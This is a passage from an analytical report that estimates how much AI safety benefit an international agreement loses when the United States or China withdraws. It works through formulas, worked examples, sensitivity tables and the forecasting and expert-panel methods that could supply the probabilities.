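5. For each other state, multiply its share by the effort it would drop in response and by the probability that the exit makes it do so. Add these results to the direct loss, and subtract the gains from any state that would do more.
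6. Multiply the total by the fraction of the agreement's planned life for which the loss lasts.

As a formula:

Total loss = T × (w × a + sum of p × v × c)

Here w is the leaving state's share of capability and a is what the agreement adds to its effort. For each other state, v is its share, c is the effort it drops and p is the probability that the exit causes the drop. T is the fraction of time from the last step. The split between direct loss and other states' responses follows Larch and Wanner, but AI safety effort is harder to measure than the tonnes of carbon they counted.

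*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race model with a stricter 0-to-1 scale, where the number is a developer's chance of avoiding disaster. Experts would find it easier to rate effort, but raising effort from 0.3 to 0.4 may reduce the danger less than raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

### A strong treaty and a declaration

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 70% of frontier capability, China has 20% and the other members together have 10%. Suppose also that the agreement adds the same amount to every member's effort.

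A US exit then directly removes 70% of what the agreement added. If it has a 0.8 probability of making China leave too, the expected loss is 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 86%. A Chinese exit directly removes 20%, but if the United States follows with the same probability, the expected loss is 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. Including the other country's response therefore raises the estimated harm of a Chinese exit from less than a third of that of a US exit to nearly 90%.

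The 76% loss is a weighted average of two outcomes. After a Chinese exit, the agreement loses 20% if the United States stays and 90% if the United States also leaves, so anyone planning for the exit has to prepare for both.

These percentages are the same for a strict treaty and a vague declaration, but the amount of safety at stake differs. The table compares a strict treaty that adds 0.4 to every member's effort with a vague declaration that adds 0.02.

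| | Strong treaty | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Added by the agreement | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| US exit, direct loss | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| US exit, China follows with probability 0.8 | 0.344 | 0.0172 |
| Chinese exit, direct loss | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| Chinese exit, US follows with probability 0.8 | 0.304 | 0.0152 |

If only China left the treaty, the loss of safety would be four times what the declaration adds with every state in it. If both leading states left, the treaty's other members would still preserve 0.04, twice what the declaration adds.

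A 0.8 chance that the other state follows is probably much too high for the declaration, because a state gains little by leaving something that hardly restrains it. China backed the second Safety Report even though the United States did not. If the chance were 0.1, a US exit from the declaration would mean a loss of 72%, and a Chinese exit a loss of 27%.

The estimate also assumes that the treaty adds equally to every state's effort, which is doubtful. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out that a great power may supply some safety alone because it benefits enough to pay the whole cost. If the United States would take half of the treaty's extra precautions anyway, the treaty adds only 0.2 to American effort and 0.26 overall, and the direct loss from a US exit falls from 0.28 to 0.14, or 54% of that total. Blomquist and colleagues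 add that great powers acting separately can provoke a race, which would offset some of this benefit.

### If the least careful developer sets the risk

The estimates so far assume that safety efforts add up. Suppose instead that everyone's safety depends on the lowest effort among the states able to build a dangerous system. If each state's effort is 0.3 without the strong treaty and 0.7 with it, one exit lowers the lowest effort from 0.7 to 0.3, which erases the treaty's entire gain. China's exit is then as bad as America's, and safety falls no further if the other state also leaves.

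Most agreements would cover some risks of each kind. If half of the benefit depends on the least careful state and the other half adds up across states, a Chinese exit removes 60% of the total benefit directly and 88% with the expected American response. The figures for a US exit are 85% and 93%.

Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, show that the agreement itself may add less in this situation. In their model, identical states don't need an agreement, so nothing would be lost if one left. When states differ, they need an agreement, but cooperation fails unless some states can pay others. With payments, even an agreement that includes every state can be stable, though the differences that make it stable tend to reduce the gains from it. For AI, this suggests the remaining states might achieve more by paying the leaving state to keep its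 safeguards than by improving their own.

### If others do more, or the state returns

Suppose the United States leaves the strong treaty, no other state follows, and every remaining state raises its effort by 0.1. Those states have 30% of capability, so they recover 0.03 of the 0.28 lost. Even if they all raised their effort from 0.7 to the maximum of 1, they would recover only 0.09, about a third of the loss.

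After a Chinese exit, the same increase of 0.1 would offset the whole loss, because the remaining states have 80% of capability and 0.8 × 0.1 equals the direct loss of 0.08. This offset is possible only where the states' efforts add together. If the risk depends on the least careful state, the common level stays at the departing state's 0.3 whatever the others do.

The loss is smaller if the absence is short and the agreement can resume where it left off. If a treaty is meant to last five years and the United States returns after one, the direct loss falls from 70% to 14% of the five-year benefit. But US developers may train models during the absence that remain in use afterward. If half of the loss persists for the remaining four years, T is (1 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 5 = 0.6, and the direct loss is 42%.

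The other state's response can also outlast the exit that caused it. If the United States returns after a year with no lasting damage, but China has followed it out and stays away, the expected loss is 14% + 16% = 30%.

Counting every year equally can be badly misleading. In Gan's 18-month scenario of full-speed development, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A state's absence during the first 12 months would overlap with at most a quarter of the danger, while an absence during the last 12 would overlap with at least three-quarters. The scenario assumes this timing, which nobody has measured.

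### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their strong-treaty values, with a permanent exit and a 0.8 chance that the other leading state follows. It lists the inputs that affect the result most first.

| Input | Values tried | Loss from a US exit | Loss from a Chinese exit | How well experts know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agreement adds | 0.02 to 0.4 | 0.02 to 0.34 | 0.02 to 0.30 | Poorly |
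| How long the loss lasts | One year in five to permanent | 0.07 to 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.30 | Poorly |
| Chance that the other leading state follows | 0 to 1 | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.08 to 0.36 | Poorly |
| How efforts combine | Adding up to least careful | 0.34 to 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.40 | Roughly, for a given risk |
| Extra effort by states that stay | 0.1 to none | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.28 to 0.30 | Poorly |
| Shares of capability | US 55%, China 35% to US 80%, China 10% | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.32 to 0.30 | Fairly well |

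How the two leading states divide 90% of capability between them is the best-known input, but one of the least important here. The split hardly matters if each state will probably follow the other out. It matters much more if neither follows, in which case the loss from a Chinese exit ranges from 0.04 to 0.14 depending on the split.

Today's shares may not last either. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, with 362 responses. In the survey, 46% expected that only two or three actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and 54% expected that dozens would. Few answers were near the middle of the scale. If the majority is right, 10% is far too low a share for the other members.

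Experts disagree just as much about what an agreement adds. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners about ways to reduce catastrophic AI risks. About three-quarters thought testing models was effective, but only 44% thought the same of international coordination, which ranked last and had the widest spread of answers. The question did not specify an agreement, so some respondents may have been thinking of today's declarations and others of a treaty with inspections.

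The direct loss is hard to estimate even in climate policy. Sælen and colleagues cite a study by Chai and others, which estimates that the US exit from the Paris Agreement reduces emission cuts by 8.8% to 13.4%, before other countries respond. Larch and Wanner's figure is 31.8%. The studies probably measure against different baselines, so anyone who uses one number without checking its baseline could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

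### Where the probabilities could come from

There appears to be no published forecast of whether China would leave an AI treaty after the United States did, or the reverse. The closest forecasts are of whether such a treaty will exist. *Forecasting AI Futures*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that in 2025, 22 forecasters gave a 16% chance that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 25% by 2035. On whether both would sign one, 26 forecasters gave 26% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Signing should be somewhat more likely, since a state can sign a treaty without becoming a party to it, but the groups are small and the wording of the questions may account for much of the difference.

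The estimate needs forecasters to give the chance that China withdraws within a year if the United States withdraws, and the chance if it stays. In a similar pair of questions on Metaculus, eleven forecasters put the chance of a US–China AI treaty at 1% if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. That gap doesn't show that a ban would make a treaty less likely, because a government hostile enough to ban TikTok may also be less willing to sign a treaty with China. Questions about withdrawal would have the same weakness, so forecasters should also say how much of the gap they attribute to the exit itself.

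Forecasters do better with specific events in the near future. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes how a Georgetown University research centre broke broad scenarios about US–China technology relations into measurable questions, such as the size of the Pentagon's AI grants. For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology asked professional forecasters how likely confidence-building measures between the two countries were to succeed. For an AI agreement, forecasters could predict whether a government will pay its next contribution or send its testing institute to the next joint exercise.

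Expert panels are better suited to estimating what an agreement adds. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts. For 18 of 24 risks, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if AI development continued as usual. The same panel could answer again assuming a particular treaty was in force, and the difference would show how much risk they thought the treaty removed. Finke considers asking an expert council to make a similar comparison, but warns that governments might reject its answer because they weigh unemployment and rogue AI differently.

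Panels can also help estimate what governments would do without a treaty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 did not count as such a restriction because the models were already public.

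Without a direct forecast, modellers must adapt answers to other questions. Aarne and Petrie needed to estimate the chance of catastrophe without international coordination. They started from a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They chose 10% because the survey allowed for the possibility of coordination and probably left out smaller catastrophes. The adjustment is reasonable, but the survey has no data on how large it should be.

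Forecasts about AI also have a mixed record. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, checks predictions about four AI benchmarks. Specialists had assigned the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, 9.7%. Both groups expected slower progress, so they might also underestimate how much developers could do during a one-year absence.

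It is less clear that specialists would be better at predicting what governments will do. *Long range subjective probability* found that they beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons over periods of up to 25 years, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' answers about advanced AI change substantially with the wording of the question. A panel should therefore include people who study Chinese politics as well as AI researchers, and the organisers should try more than one wording. The Council on Foreign Relations survey would be a poor guide to Beijing's response, since 84% of the respondents who gave a location were in North America and 3% were in East Asia and the Pacific.

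Any probability from such a group should come with a range. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, six forecasters and five experts spent three hours estimating the chance that a US government project would build the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold. They settled on 34%, with a 90% range of 11% to 61%. If the chance of the United States following China out of a treaty had the same range, the expected loss from a Chinese exit would be between 28% and 63%.

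Scenario exercises are better at revealing how officials might respond than how often they would. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran one six times for the research organisation RAND. Participants advised the US president after learning that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within a year. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. The chance that the United States follows a Chinese exit may therefore depend heavily on who advises the president.

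Six runs of an exercise are too few to estimate a probability. If the United States followed China out in four of six runs, the 95% range for the true rate would be about 22% to 96%, even if players behaved exactly as officials would. Exercises can still help experts notice responses they left out of the formula. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that people who ran the role-playing game Intelligence Rising came to see guarantees of each state's autonomy as critical to a good outcome. A state that left might return in exchange for such a guarantee, which would shorten its absence.

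### Common errors

Counting signatures gives every state the same weight, so it can understate a loss. If the United States and China leave a treaty with 50 members, 96% of the signatures remain, but in the worked example 90% of the added safety is gone. Counting can also overstate a loss. India's exit from the Paris Agreement would remove a signature, but its pledge required no cut in emissions.

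Another mistake is to treat every later withdrawal as a response to the first. A war over Taiwan might make both leading states leave within weeks, and 53% of respondents in the Council on Foreign Relations survey thought a US–China conflict would fragment AI governance. If China has an 80% chance of leaving after a US exit and a 30% chance otherwise, p is at most the difference, 0.5, which lowers the expected loss from 86% to 80%. If the same figures apply to the US after a Chinese exit, the expected loss falls from 76% to 55%.

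The expected loss before an exit is smaller than the loss after one, because the exit may not happen. If the United States has a 10% chance of leaving, and leaving would cause an 86% loss, the expected loss today is 8.6%. The 86% figure is the right one for planning a response to an exit, and the 8.6% figure for deciding whether the treaty is worth signing.

Finally, an agreement's survival doesn't show that it is still effective. If both leading states left the strong treaty, it could survive with a tenth of its original effect. Conversely, if an agreement ends but its members write the same safety rules into national law and enforce them, c is zero for each of those states, and the agreement's end reduces safety only slightly.
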